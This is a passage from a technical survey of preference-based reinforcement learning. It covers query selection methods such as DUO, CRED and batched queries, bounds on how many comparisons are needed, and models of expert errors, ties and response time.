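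The choice of queries seems to account for a good part of the gain. When the researchers changed only how PEBBLE chose its queries, it improved considerably on the three tasks they tested. Their own method did worse when it took a fifth or half of its queries from the full record of past runs.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the thesis, whose learner did well choosing from runs of any age. Every query there included the best run so far, whereas both of PEBBLE's segments could come from early failures. The 2016 version of the cycle is closer still to the remedy, since its new candidates come only from the current policy. But if the expert is asked only about recent behaviour, the learned reward may be wrong about states the policy reaches later, and on some tasks progress stalled once the queries stopped.

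### Likely runs instead of recent ones

An old run may still resemble what the policy does now, and a rule based on age would discard it. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, therefore score each stored run by how likely the current policy would be to choose the same actions:

$$O(\tau)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The learner never chooses runs that score below average, and it chooses the others in proportion to how far above average they score. It then looks for pairs of segments from these runs on which three reward networks disagree. It drops any pair for which all three predict the same winner and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability that a given segment wins. Predictions of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give a gap of 0.1, while 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.8. Both sets average 0.5, but the predictions in the first are all close to 0.5, so the networks would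 learn little from the expert's answer.

With a simulated expert, *DUO* did better than five other methods on most of seven tasks, though the method of Hu and colleagues was slightly ahead on one running task. *DUO* also discards redundant queries, so its query budget lasted further into training. On the four-legged walking task, the other methods improved when their queries were spread out in the same way, but *DUO* stayed ahead, so some of its advantage comes from the timing of its queries.

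One person who already knew the task answered 150 queries each from *DUO* and PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with *DUO* succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. One user and one training run per method are too few to tell how typical this result is.

### Changing the situation as well as the trajectories

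Every rule so far treats the environment as fixed. If the laptop is always far from the arm's path, no pair of coffee runs can show how much the expert cares about the laptop. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner rearrange the objects in simulation before querying the expert. For each proposed layout, the learner samples several very different sets of weights from its current beliefs, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search uses Bayesian optimisation to propose layouts where that gain is likely to be high, and the nested search takes a lot of computation.

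In simulation, Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards. *CRED* reached 0.998 for a moon lander with adjustable wind, 0.979 for a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot crossing different kinds of ground. A learner that showed the expert runs from its current best-guess policy, with some random actions added, stopped improving at a correlation of about 0.6. Changing the environment at random worked worse than searching for a good one, except in the delivery task, where random runs in random environments were competitive.

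They then asked 25 people to answer six queries per task with each of three methods. The median correlation for the table task was 0.97 with *CRED*, 0.75 with random runs in random layouts, and 0.51 with the best-guess policy. For the delivery task it was 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. *CRED*'s lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random runs on the table task. The researchers had told the participants what to prefer, for instance to keep the cup away from electronics, so the study measured how well people could convey a preference they had been given.

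The best-guess policy did poorly in Tung and colleagues' study, while Hu and colleagues did best by asking about what the policy was doing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues trained one policy for one environment, where errors in the reward do little harm if they concern situations the policy never visits. Tung and colleagues tested the reward across a wide range of feature values, which a robot would need it to handle if someone rearranged the table. They did not measure how well policies trained on the learned rewards performed.

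### Asking ten questions at once

Choosing each query carefully makes the expert wait. When Biyik and colleagues designed queries one at a time by information gain, each took between 36 and 146 seconds to produce, depending on the task. Producing them in batches of ten reduced the average to about 3 seconds per query. For 60 queries on a driving task, batching cuts the total wait from about 36 minutes to about 3. Several people with similar preferences can also split a batch and answer at the same time.

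In a batch of ten queries, the learner chooses the tenth without knowing the answers to the other nine, so it usually needs more queries in total. The simplest method, taking the ten queries with the highest individual information gain, tends to pick ten nearly identical queries. Ideally the learner would maximise the information gain of the whole batch, but there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 queries from a shortlist of 200.

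Biyik and colleagues instead use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. Each query has a score $q_i$, its information gain, and each pair of queries has a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing two queries together is then proportional to

$$q_i^2\,q_j^2\,(1-s_{ij}^2)$$

Two queries that each have a score of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other get a value of 0.19. Replacing one with a less informative query, which has a score of 0.7 but a similarity of only 0.1 to the other, raises the value to 0.49. The learner builds the batch by repeatedly adding the query that most increases the corresponding value for the whole set.

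With 100 simulated users per task, this method learned the true weights best on four of five tasks. On the fifth, the moon lander, the best was a simpler method that repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and discards the less informative one. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries was the worst method overall. *DUO* also filters its batches for variety. It has no hand-chosen features for comparing queries, so it describes each pair by the step-by-step difference in predicted reward, groups similar pairs, and asks about one from each group.

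The comparison with single queries somewhat favors the batch methods. The one-at-a-time method designed new trajectories from scratch, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs generated in advance, so the saving in time comes partly from that pool. The search for new trajectories also failed on two tasks, which made single queries look less informative than they could be. Biyik and colleagues expect that choosing single queries from the same pool would need fewer answers than batches, but would be too slow, because the learner would have to rescore the whole pool after each answer. They suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, since the first few answers change the learner's beliefs the most.

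## How many comparisons does the expert have to make?

On classic reinforcement learning test problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, learners typically need 5 to 40 comparisons to find an optimal policy, according to a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. The survey also describes a chess program that used 2.12 million. The total depends heavily on whether the learner can choose the comparisons and on how reliable the answers are, and neither is obvious from a published count.

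### Four tasks, 16 to 41 queries

In the 2016 experiments, Wirth and colleagues ran each task for a fixed number of rounds. The learner made two queries in the first round and one in each later round, so it made one more query than there were rounds.

| Task | Features | Steps per run | Rounds | Queries | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 25 | not given | about 25 | about 25 | about 250 |
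| Bicycle | 400 | 50 | 25 | 26 | 250 |
| Pendulum | 700 | 60 | 40 | 41 | 400 |
| Acrobot | 300 | up to 500 | 15 | 16 | 150 |

The reported results are medians over 20 trials of each task, or 10 for the acrobot. The grid world would be easy with ordinary rewards, but it is harder with comparisons because several squares have almost the same reward and the learner has to reconstruct the small differences.

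On the acrobot, the learner reached the goal in a median of 211.3 steps, against 385.2 for every-visit preference Monte Carlo, but this result depends on the guarantee that every trial produced a preference within three rounds. If one random run in 20 reaches the goal, a random pair includes a success only about 10 per cent of the time. Four random queries, the number in the first three rounds, would then produce a preference in only a third of trials. In the other two thirds, a human expert would have answered four queries without telling the learner anything.

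The query counts are also limits set in advance, so they don't show when the expert could have stopped. In Wirth's thesis, for instance, five queries were usually enough on the bicycle task. Researchers can see this afterwards by plotting the hidden reward. A real user can't plot it, and would have to watch the policy and decide whether it is good enough.

### Twenty-six answers for 250 runs

At 20 seconds per query, the bicycle learner's 26 queries take the expert about nine minutes. Comparing every pair within each batch of ten would require 1,125 queries and take her more than six hours.

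Even 1,125 answers would not rank all 250 runs, because none of them would compare runs from different batches. These runs form 31,125 possible pairs. Finding the best run by elimination alone would take 249 comparisons. With 26 comparisons from the expert, the learner has to rely on the learned reward for the rest.

### Fifteen rankings to match a demonstration

*APRIL* needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, averaged over 101 runs on each of two tasks. In one, Akrour and colleagues gave an underpowered car up to 1,000 steps to climb a hill. In the other, a cancer treatment task, the learner set a drug dose each month for a year, and the simulated expert preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

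Both tasks took about the same number of rankings, although the treatment controller had more than ten times as many weights as the car controller. The learner searches for the weights without the expert, so a larger controller mainly requires more runs.

The simulated expert in the car task was also more helpful than the one in the acrobot task. It preferred the car that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer, so its answer was informative even when both runs failed. A person might judge failed runs the same way, but here the programmers supplied the rule, which built in the knowledge that getting closer is a sign of progress.

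Programs gave all the answers in both the 2012 and 2016 benchmarks. According to the survey, nearly all other methods of the period were also tested on standard problems with preferences computed from a numerical reward.

### Why did chess take two million?

The pendulum learner had far more features than the chess program but used far fewer answers. It had 41 answers for 700 features, while the chess program had about 15 features and more than 140,000 preferences per feature.

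The 2.12 million preferences came from existing annotations of published games, so no expert had to answer that many queries. The learner couldn't choose which positions to compare, so many of the preferences probably added little new information.

The annotations were also noisy, especially for positions of similar value. An expert who never errs needs to compare two options only once. If an expert picks the better option 60 per cent of the time and each answer is independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random error, shows that about 150 answers are enough for the majority to be right with 95 per cent confidence. At 51 per cent, the number rises to about 15,000. A learner with a reward function can average over similar pairs instead of repeating the same one, but it still needs many more answers than it would from a reliable expert.

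The chess program also had a demanding target, a hand-crafted evaluation function that was already close to optimal. The compact program in Wirth's thesis improved little after the first quarter of its data, so much less data might have produced nearly the same result.

These differences make it hard to attribute the spread to a single cause. The number of features alone is a poor guide to how many comparisons are needed, because features matter mainly for the knowledge they contain. Neural-network rewards, which learn their own features, needed several hundred comparisons in the survey's examples. Wirth and colleagues warn that even papers on the same task usually can't be compared directly, because they may use different features, noise levels or limits on the actions.

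### What the totals leave out

The published totals are for a single trial, after the settings had been tuned. Trying five values for the cap on policy updates, once each, would take 130 answers on the bicycle task, five times the reported total. Someone with a new robot might be able to reuse the settings from the experiments, but Wirth and colleagues didn't test this.

Repeated trials add many more comparisons. The 2016 paper compares three ways of fitting the reward on three of the tasks, with 20 trials of each. Together with the acrobot trials, these used about 5,700 simulated answers, not counting tuning or the competing methods. *APRIL* used more than 7,500, because it needed at least 15 rankings per run, with 101 runs on the car task and 101 at each of four levels of randomness in the treatment task. Experiments on this scale would be very expensive with human experts.

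The results are also medians of 20 trials, whereas a user gets only one. Half of the trials end with a policy no better than the median, and a user whose trial goes badly may have to start again. If one trial in four failed and the user could recognise the failure only at the end, the bicycle task would take about 35 answers on average instead of 26.

In the few studies with human experts, the totals are harder to establish. The survey describes a real robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, standing or running. Its performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates, averaged over five trials, but Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many preferences it had used. In a study of simulated household tasks, the user picked the best of five trajectories 20 times. Each pick implies four pairwise preferences, so the total is 20 if we count picks and 80 if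 we count preferences. An expert also scored 2,100 trajectories across 35 tasks, an average of 60 per task, so that the researchers could check the result.

### There may be no best policy

Counting the comparisons needed to find the best policy assumes that a best policy exists. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that there may be no unique best policy, even if the expert compares runs by total reward and never makes a mistake.

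The difficulty arises because the expert compares runs while the learner has to choose a policy. If chance plays a part, the same policy produces good runs and bad ones. A natural definition is that one policy beats another if its runs win more than half of the comparisons. Suppose each of three policies for the coffee arm leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible rewards | Average | Beats |
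|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, in 5 of 9 pairings |

The nine runs are ranked from 1 to 9, and the best run belongs to policy A. But every policy loses to one of the others, so no policy is the best.

Ranking the policies by average reward removes the cycle, but the expert's answers may not reveal the averages, even if they contain no errors. If A's best run were worth 90 instead of 9, A's average would rise from 5 to 32, but the expert would give the same answers. Xu and colleagues describe a policy that earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but wins only 10 per cent of the comparisons between them.

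An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she is more likely to notice a large difference than a small one. With a temperature of 1, she would prefer the first policy's run about 52 per cent of the time, and the learner can use such proportions to infer how much better one run is than another.

Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the expert's preferences between policies reflect the difference in their average rewards $v$:

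$$P(\pi_1\text{ beats }\pi_2)-\tfrac12\ \ge\ C_0\,(v_{\pi_1}-v_{\pi_2})\quad\text{whenever } v_{\pi_1}>v_{\pi_2}$$

Here $C_0$ is a positive constant. Under this assumption, the policy with the highest average beats every worse policy. The assumption holds if the probability of preferring a run rises in proportion to its lead in reward. It also holds if the environment is deterministic and the expert picks the better run with some fixed probability above one half. *APRIL*'s cancer task has random transitions and an error-free expert, so it meets neither condition, and cycles are possible in principle.

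A learner that fits a reward and maximises its average, like the four-step cycle, will always settle on some policy. But if the expert's answers don't determine the size of the rewards, its choice depends partly on how the fitting method sets them. Another option is a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of policies that no other policy beats more than half the time. If A, B and C were the only policies, choosing among them at random would be a von Neumann winner. Xu and colleagues set this idea aside because finding such a mixture usually involves an exponential number of policies.

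### From nine comparisons to three thousand

A test problem in the same paper shows how noise affects the number of comparisons. An agent crosses a four-by-four grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Three randomly chosen squares each contain a reward of 1/3.

There are 20 routes, so elimination would take 19 comparisons with an expert who never errs. Working backwards from the goal takes only nine, because both moves are possible at only nine squares. At each of these, the learner asks the expert to compare going right with going down, each followed by the best route already found from there to the goal. No method can guarantee success with fewer than five yes-or-no answers, because four answers can distinguish only 16 routes.

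If the expert follows the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1, she picks the better of two routes that differ by one reward about 58 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of getting all nine decisions right, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 330 repetitions of each, or roughly 3,000 comparisons in total. This estimate is cautious, but it shows that the quality of her answers can affect the total far more than the number of routes does.

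Xu and colleagues use the same backward method for their general bound. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run, and scale the rewards so that the best policy earns at most 1. The learner should find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. Errors can add up over $H$ steps, so each decision has to be accurate to about $\varepsilon/H$. An expert may favour the better of two such close options by a margin proportional to $\varepsilon/H$, which takes on the order of $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ answers to detect. Repeating this for every action in every state gives

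$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{S}{\delta}\right)$$

comparisons. Some problems need at least on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the method, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of about $H^2$.

The grid has 15 squares to move from, two actions and six steps. With $\varepsilon=1/3$, the two formulas give about 9,700 and 270, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the experiments, Xu and colleagues allowed 30 to 120 runs, enough for at most 60 comparisons. With a nearly error-free expert, their method almost always found the best route. With a temperature of 1, the results of all three methods they tested varied widely.

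The learner could succeed with fewer comparisons than even the smaller figure because that figure is for the hardest problems of a given size, where the expert's answers are nearly random. The grid was easier, and the expert nearly always chose correctly. The formulas are therefore poor predictors of how many queries a particular task needs, though they help explain why 60 comparisons were too few for consistent results with the noisier expert.

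A learner without a simulator also has to reach each state before it can ask about it, so there is a trade-off between the expert's time and the robot's. Xu and colleagues analyse two versions of their method for this case:

| Version | Comparisons | Steps taken by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy for every state | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Same number of runs for every state | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

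These are only the leading terms. On the grid, the second version would need 2.5 times as many comparisons but one eighteenth as many steps. If people answer the queries and a simulator produces the runs, the first version is clearly better.

### When there are too many states to count

The pendulum has infinitely many states, so a bound that grows with $S$ gives no guarantee for it. The earliest guarantee, in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), is a bound on regret, the reward lost while learning. Xu and colleagues point out that this bound holds only in the long run, and that reaching that stage could take time exponential in $H$.

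Later analyses replace the number of states with other measures of difficulty. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) bounds the regret of learners that estimate the dynamics and the preferences by regression, and gives a lower bound for the linear case. In each episode, the learner keeps the policies that could still be nearly optimal and runs the two it would learn the most from.

The bound proved by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, depends on how different the situations are that different policies lead to. They measure this with the coverability coefficient

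$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu$ is a single distribution chosen to cover all the policies as well as possible. The coefficient is never larger than $SA$, because a uniform $\mu$ already achieves that, but it can be small even when there are infinitely many states. If the reward and value functions have about $d$ adjustable parameters, the learner needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on how noisy the expert is.

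That guarantee doesn't extend to the four-step cycle, which fits a reward to the answers before improving the policy. Chen and colleagues instead fit the reward and the action values together, favouring combinations that predict a high return. They show that fitting the reward first can leave a learner stuck in a region where it collects no useful data, even if it is optimistic about the action values afterwards. In the worst case, no number of runs is enough. The 2016 benchmarks show that fitting the reward first often works in practice, but it could still fail on some tasks.

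Chen and colleagues also prove that judging whole runs instead of rewarding each step can exponentially increase the number of runs a learner needs. In their example, each run lasts only two steps and the learner already knows the dynamics. It needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs if it sees a reward for each step, where $d$ is the number of features, but the number grows exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total. Comparisons presumably do no better, since they contain less information than the totals. The reward in the example is a nonlinear function of the features, so the result doesn't apply to the linear rewards that Wirth and colleagues fitted.

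### Starting with old comparisons

The theories so far assume that the learner starts with no comparisons. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) let it start with comparisons already made. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and dynamics. In each episode it draws two guesses from this distribution, works out the best policy for each, runs both, and asks for one comparison. Unlike in the four-step cycle, neither run has to be the best so far.

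Only the quality of the final policy counts in their analysis, so the learner can try poor policies along the way if they are informative. After $K$ comparisons, the expected gap between the final policy and the best one is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}}$$

By this formula, halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the run length takes eight times as many to keep the same gap. The 2012 and 2016 benchmarks can't test these predictions because they didn't vary run length or required accuracy while keeping the rest of the task the same.

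Old comparisons reduce the bound by a factor that depends on their number and the rater's error rate. Taken literally, the formula implies that 40 old comparisons with an error rate of at most 10 per cent reduce the number of new ones by a factor of about 1,500, however many states the task has. That is hard to believe for a large task, where 40 comparisons would miss most of the states. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage weakens the guarantee, but the factor does not explicitly include coverage.

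Their simulations on two small tasks, one of them the hill-climbing car, support the more modest claim that old comparisons help. The final policy was better when the learner had more old comparisons, and when the rater knew the true reward better or answered more consistently. The learner also did better than two earlier methods, though one of them received none of the old comparisons.

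## How hard is each comparison, and what if the expert errs or cannot choose?

An expert with 26 queries to answer may need ten minutes or an hour, depending on how long the runs are and how much they differ. For each query, she has to watch two runs, remember both and weigh their differences. The harder this is, the more often she picks the worse run, and she can't rank some pairs at all.

### What one query takes

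In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), 30 participants took 28.6 seconds on average to compare two options described by several criteria, with a median of about 20 seconds and a maximum of 110. Some of the slowest comparisons may have involved very similar options. These participants did not have to watch a robot move. The fatigued participants in the study of assistive robots from the first section averaged one comparison every 44 seconds. At that rate, 26 queries would take 19 minutes.

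With a physical robot, watching demonstrations can take most of the session. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained a small wheeled robot to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. After each 80-step demonstration, the expert triggered the robot's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse", then returned it to its starting position. The computation was quick, so the demonstrations took nearly all of the time.

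Experiments with simulated experts don't show how long a person would take to judge each comparison. In *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), a program judged bicycle rides of up to 30,000 steps. At 50 steps a second, a person would need ten minutes to watch a ride of that length. Shorter clips would take less time, but then somebody has to know which starting situations are worth showing, and the expert may not see how the run ends.

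Comparing each new run with the best so far also saves time, because the expert has already seen one of the two. In the four-step cycle, 26 queries would take 52 viewings if she watched both runs every time, but only 28 if she relied on her memory of the best run (four for the two opening pairs and one for each of the 24 later queries). Akrour and colleagues chose this arrangement because it is less tiring. However, if the same run stays the best for ten queries, she may remember it only vaguely when she judges the tenth new run. Akrour and colleagues left a direct test of the two arrangements for later work.

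An expert can judge some runs without watching them. Tung and colleagues drew each path as arrows on a picture of the table or the street map, so participants could compare two routes without waiting for the robot. This works for preferences about where the robot goes, but arrows can't show whether the cup wobbled.

### Both bad, then both good

Akrour and colleagues argue that the first and last queries are the hardest. At the start, the robot behaves so badly that the expert may find both runs equally useless. In the coffee task, the robot may drop the cup immediately in one run and a second later in the other. Near the end, it delivers the coffee neatly in both runs, which differ only by a centimetre or two in distance from the laptop. In both cases, the expert is more likely to pick the wrong run because the true rewards are close. She may also lose interest if her answers seem to achieve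 little, making her answers less consistent and the next queries worse.

In their grid-world simulations, the expert made mistakes most often in the early queries, and the error rate fell as the robot improved. These results support the claim about early queries better than the claim about late ones, which rests on the standard assumption that people confuse options of similar value.

Two studies of people answering other kinds of questions give further clues. *Beyond Labels* (2026) compared response times for the first five queries, those around the 200th, and those around the 1,000th, and found no detectable difference between these stages after accounting for the number of words shown in a query. Response times don't show whether the answers were accurate, though, and results for sets of words may not apply to robot movements. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people answered the same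 moral scenarios more than once, and their answers were less stable on the more difficult ones. Different people also agreed less often about the scenarios on which individuals changed their answers.

### A threshold for reliable answers

*Programming by Feedback* describes the expert's mistakes with one number, $\delta$. Let $z$ be the true reward of the first run minus that of the second. The expert then prefers the first run with probability

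$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } z<-\delta\\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta+z}{2\delta} & \text{if } -\delta\le z\le\delta\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } z>\delta\end{cases}$$

If one run is better than the other by more than $\delta$, the expert never errs. If they are equally good, she picks at random, and in between, her chance of being right rises linearly with the difference. With $\delta=1$ and a difference of 0.5, she is right with probability $1.5/2$, so one answer in four is wrong.

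The learner doesn't know $\delta$. If it assumed a single fixed value for the whole session, one bad slip could do lasting damage. Suppose the expert looks away and picks a run that is worse by 2. Under any $\delta$ below 2, the true weights would make this answer impossible, so the learner would have to rule them out or treat all her other answers as much less reliable than they are. Akrour and colleagues therefore let $\delta$ take a new value for every answer, anywhere between 0 and a limit $M$ with equal probability. Averaging over these values gives

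$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\Big(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\Big)\quad\text{for } 0<|z|\le M$$

This version also allows for an expert who changes her mind, or for several experts taking turns, but the learner may take longer to identify the reward. The table compares both versions with the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry model.

| Margin in true reward | Correct with $\delta=1$ | Correct with $\delta$ between 0 and 1 | Correct under the sigmoid, steepness 1 |
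|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 92% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The limit $M$ is in the same units as the reward, which makes it easier to choose than the steepness of a sigmoid. But a mistake about runs whose rewards differ by more than $M$ still counts as impossible, so setting $M$ too low brings back the original problem. The sigmoid leaves some chance of a mistake at any margin.

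### When the best run loses by mistake

In the earlier coffee example, C is the best run so far, with a true reward of 6, and the learner asks the expert to compare it with D, which is worth 5.5. With $\delta=1$, the expert has a one in four chance of wrongly picking D. If that happens and the learner keeps only the winner, it drops C and compares later runs with D. A new run worth 5.8 could then replace D as the best so far, even though C was better.

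The mistake also affects the learned reward. C differs from D exactly as A differs from B, so the wrong answer contradicts the expert's first answer that A beats B. A learner that uses the sigmoid will treat the two answers as a draw, which pulls the smoothness weight towards two thirds of the progress weight, when the true ratio is one half. It may then start to practise movements that are smoother and slower than the expert wants.

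A run that stays the best for a long time has to win many such queries. If ten challengers in a row are each worse than C by 0.5, C has only about a 6 per cent chance of beating them all. Replacing C with one of them makes the best run worse by only 0.5, but several such mistakes can add up.

Near-ties lead to the most mistakes but not to the greatest losses. For a positive margin $z$ below $\delta$, the average loss is the margin times the probability of an error:

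$$z\cdot\frac{\delta-z}{2\delta}$$

With $\delta=1$, this is 0.024 at a margin of 0.05 and peaks at 0.125 at a margin of 0.5. Errors on the late queries, which the expert finds hard, therefore do little harm to the best-so-far trajectory. Akrour and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify having their learner choose queries as if the expert never erred. They prove that this shortcut changes the expected utility of selection by at most about a twentieth of $M$. The learner still allows for mistakes when it updates its beliefs about the reward.

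The learner can recover from a mistake if it fits the reward to all the answers and gives no single answer too much weight. This happened with the wheeled robot in *Interactive Robot Education*, which the authors trained five times, acting as the experts themselves. In one session, the third answer wrongly favoured a run that spent much less time at the goal. The learner then gave its highest weight to the state in which the robot couldn't see its target, and its policy went wrong. It recovered one query later, and by the fifth answer the policies from all five sessions reached the goal. Recovery was easy in this task because it had only 16 states and five actions. With hundreds of features, the mistake might not contradict any other answer.

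The learner can also repeat the query and take the majority answer. If each answer has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 16 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 10 per cent. Asking three times thus triples the expert's work but removes only a little over a third of the errors. Repetition helps even less if the errors aren't independent. An expert who remembers her first answer may repeat it, and if she can't see a small spill from where she sits, she will miss it every time.

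The learner can also let a past winner return, as in the later version of the cycle from Wirth's thesis. One more query comparing C and D would restore C three times out of four, but the learner has to pick that pair out of hundreds. Mistakes about the best run also matter less if the learner doesn't use that run as the final result. When the expert ends a session in *Interactive Robot Education*, the robot returns the policy with the highest expected reward given all the answers, regardless of which run won last.

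### Actual and assumed competence

A learner that allows for mistakes must also assume how common they are. *Programming by Feedback* tests what happens when that assumption is wrong. In a grid world with 25 squares, the simulated expert's $\delta$ varied up to a limit $M_E$, and the learner assumed a limit of $M_A$. Akrour and colleagues tried values of ¼, ½ and 1 for both, but never let the learner overestimate the expert. They ran each of the six combinations 21 times.

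The expert's actual competence mattered most, followed by the learner's assumption about it. A learner that badly underestimated a good expert ($M_E=¼$, $M_A=1$) still learned faster than one that correctly assessed a mediocre expert ($M_E=M_A=½$).

The expert's error rate depends partly on the learner. Surprisingly, the simulated expert made more mistakes when the learner underestimated her reliability, although the program that simulated her had not changed. A learner that assumes her answers are unreliable changes its estimate of the reward slowly, so it keeps producing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. When the learner treats a good expert's answers as reliable, it improves quickly, so the runs it shows her differ more clearly and she makes fewer mistakes.

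This doesn't mean that a learner should always trust the expert, because the experiment left out the riskier case, in which the learner overestimates the expert's competence. It would then rely too heavily on her wrong answers and might rule out the correct weights altogether. An accurate estimate of her competence is probably best, but a learner with a new user has few answers to base one on.

The same paper applies the method to Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, which had to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. The robot had three possible actions and made ten moves per demonstration. Averaged over five runs, the method needed 10 queries with 13 possible states and a target at least five moves away, and 24 queries with 20 states and a target ten moves away. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a user can teach simple behaviours in minutes. But they don't say whether a person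 or a program judged the Nao's movements, and they report no error rate for those judgements, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method copes with human mistakes.

Wirth tested the later version of the four-step cycle on two tasks in which the expert made errors. For the pendulum, he added random noise to the reward before working out which run the simulated expert preferred. Small amounts made little difference, because an answer changes only if the noise reverses the order of the two runs. With the largest amount, a standard deviation of 20, the learner needed many more queries but still improved. This result is hard to apply to a human expert because he varied the noise in the reward and not the share of wrong answers.

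The other task was the bicycle task from the second section, which compared Wirth's method with programming by feedback and used the error model from programming by feedback. The simulated expert made more mistakes with Wirth's method, which supports his explanation that its runs are more alike. As in the grid world, the choice of runs affected how often the expert was wrong.

### Making the choice easier

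If the learner influences the error rate, it can try to ask questions that people find easy. After each condition of their study, Tung and colleagues asked their 25 participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that choosing between the trajectories was easy. They also measured mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

| How the learner produced the runs | Ease of choosing (median) | Workload (median) |
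|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 6 | 1.83 |
| Current best-guess policy, with some random variation | 5 | 2.33 |
| Random runs in random layouts | 4.5 | 2.67 |

*CRED* shows the person the best trajectories for two different guesses about her preferences. Each trajectory therefore has a recognisable purpose, and the two differ in something that might matter to her. Random trajectories may not reach the goal. In the simulated delivery task, the learner had learned about as much from random trajectories as from *CRED*'s queries, but people found the random ones harder to interpret, which a test with simulated experts could not have revealed. The study used only six queries per task and method, so it doesn't show whether easier queries also prevent fatigue over a long session.

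Merker and colleagues make the choice easier by telling people what to look at. Their robot identifies the features the person neglected in earlier demonstrations, then shows two trajectories that differ in those features and asks the person to focus on them. For the coffee task, it might say that it is unsure how close it may come to the person nearby. In their user study, choosing queries this way and explaining them each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

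The robot then interprets the answer as if the person had ignored every feature her explanation doesn't mention. The model multiplies each feature's weight by an attention level, which it sets to zero for the unmentioned features. If the person in fact chose the run because it stayed further from the laptop, the robot would wrongly credit her choice to the distance from the person. This is less likely if the two runs differ only in the feature she mentions, but such pairs may be hard to find, since moving the arm usually changes several features at once.

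People can also compare groups of runs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that places similar runs close together in a branching diagram. Users select two groups, watch the videos, move runs between groups if necessary, and say which group is closer to the behaviour they want. Expert users produced 86.7 per cent more preferences this way than by comparing pairs. In simulations of six robotics tasks, the resulting policies earned 69 per cent more reward. But one judgement about two groups counts as several preferences, so users didn't necessarily make 86.7 per cent more decisions. They also have more to do, because they have to explore the runs as well as choose between them.

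A learner can also get more information from each answer, without extra work from the expert, by timing it. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one of them is far enough ahead. In this model, stronger preferences produce faster answers. If the expert picks A over B in two seconds but needs twenty to pick C over D, the learner can infer that her first preference is stronger, although each answer is a single bit. With trajectories, however, the learner would have to separate the time she spends deciding from the time she spends watching, and a slow answer may only mean that somebody interrupted her.

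### When neither run is better

Sometimes the expert can't give a preference however easy the learner makes the question. If two runs are equally good, she can declare a tie, and the learner can use this as evidence that their rewards are close. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Davidson, from 1970, gives ties a probability of their own:

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{z/2}+e^{-z/2}+\nu}$$

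The larger $\nu$ is, the more often the expert declares a tie. With $\nu=1$, she does so a third of the time if the runs are equal and 12 per cent of the time if they differ by 4.

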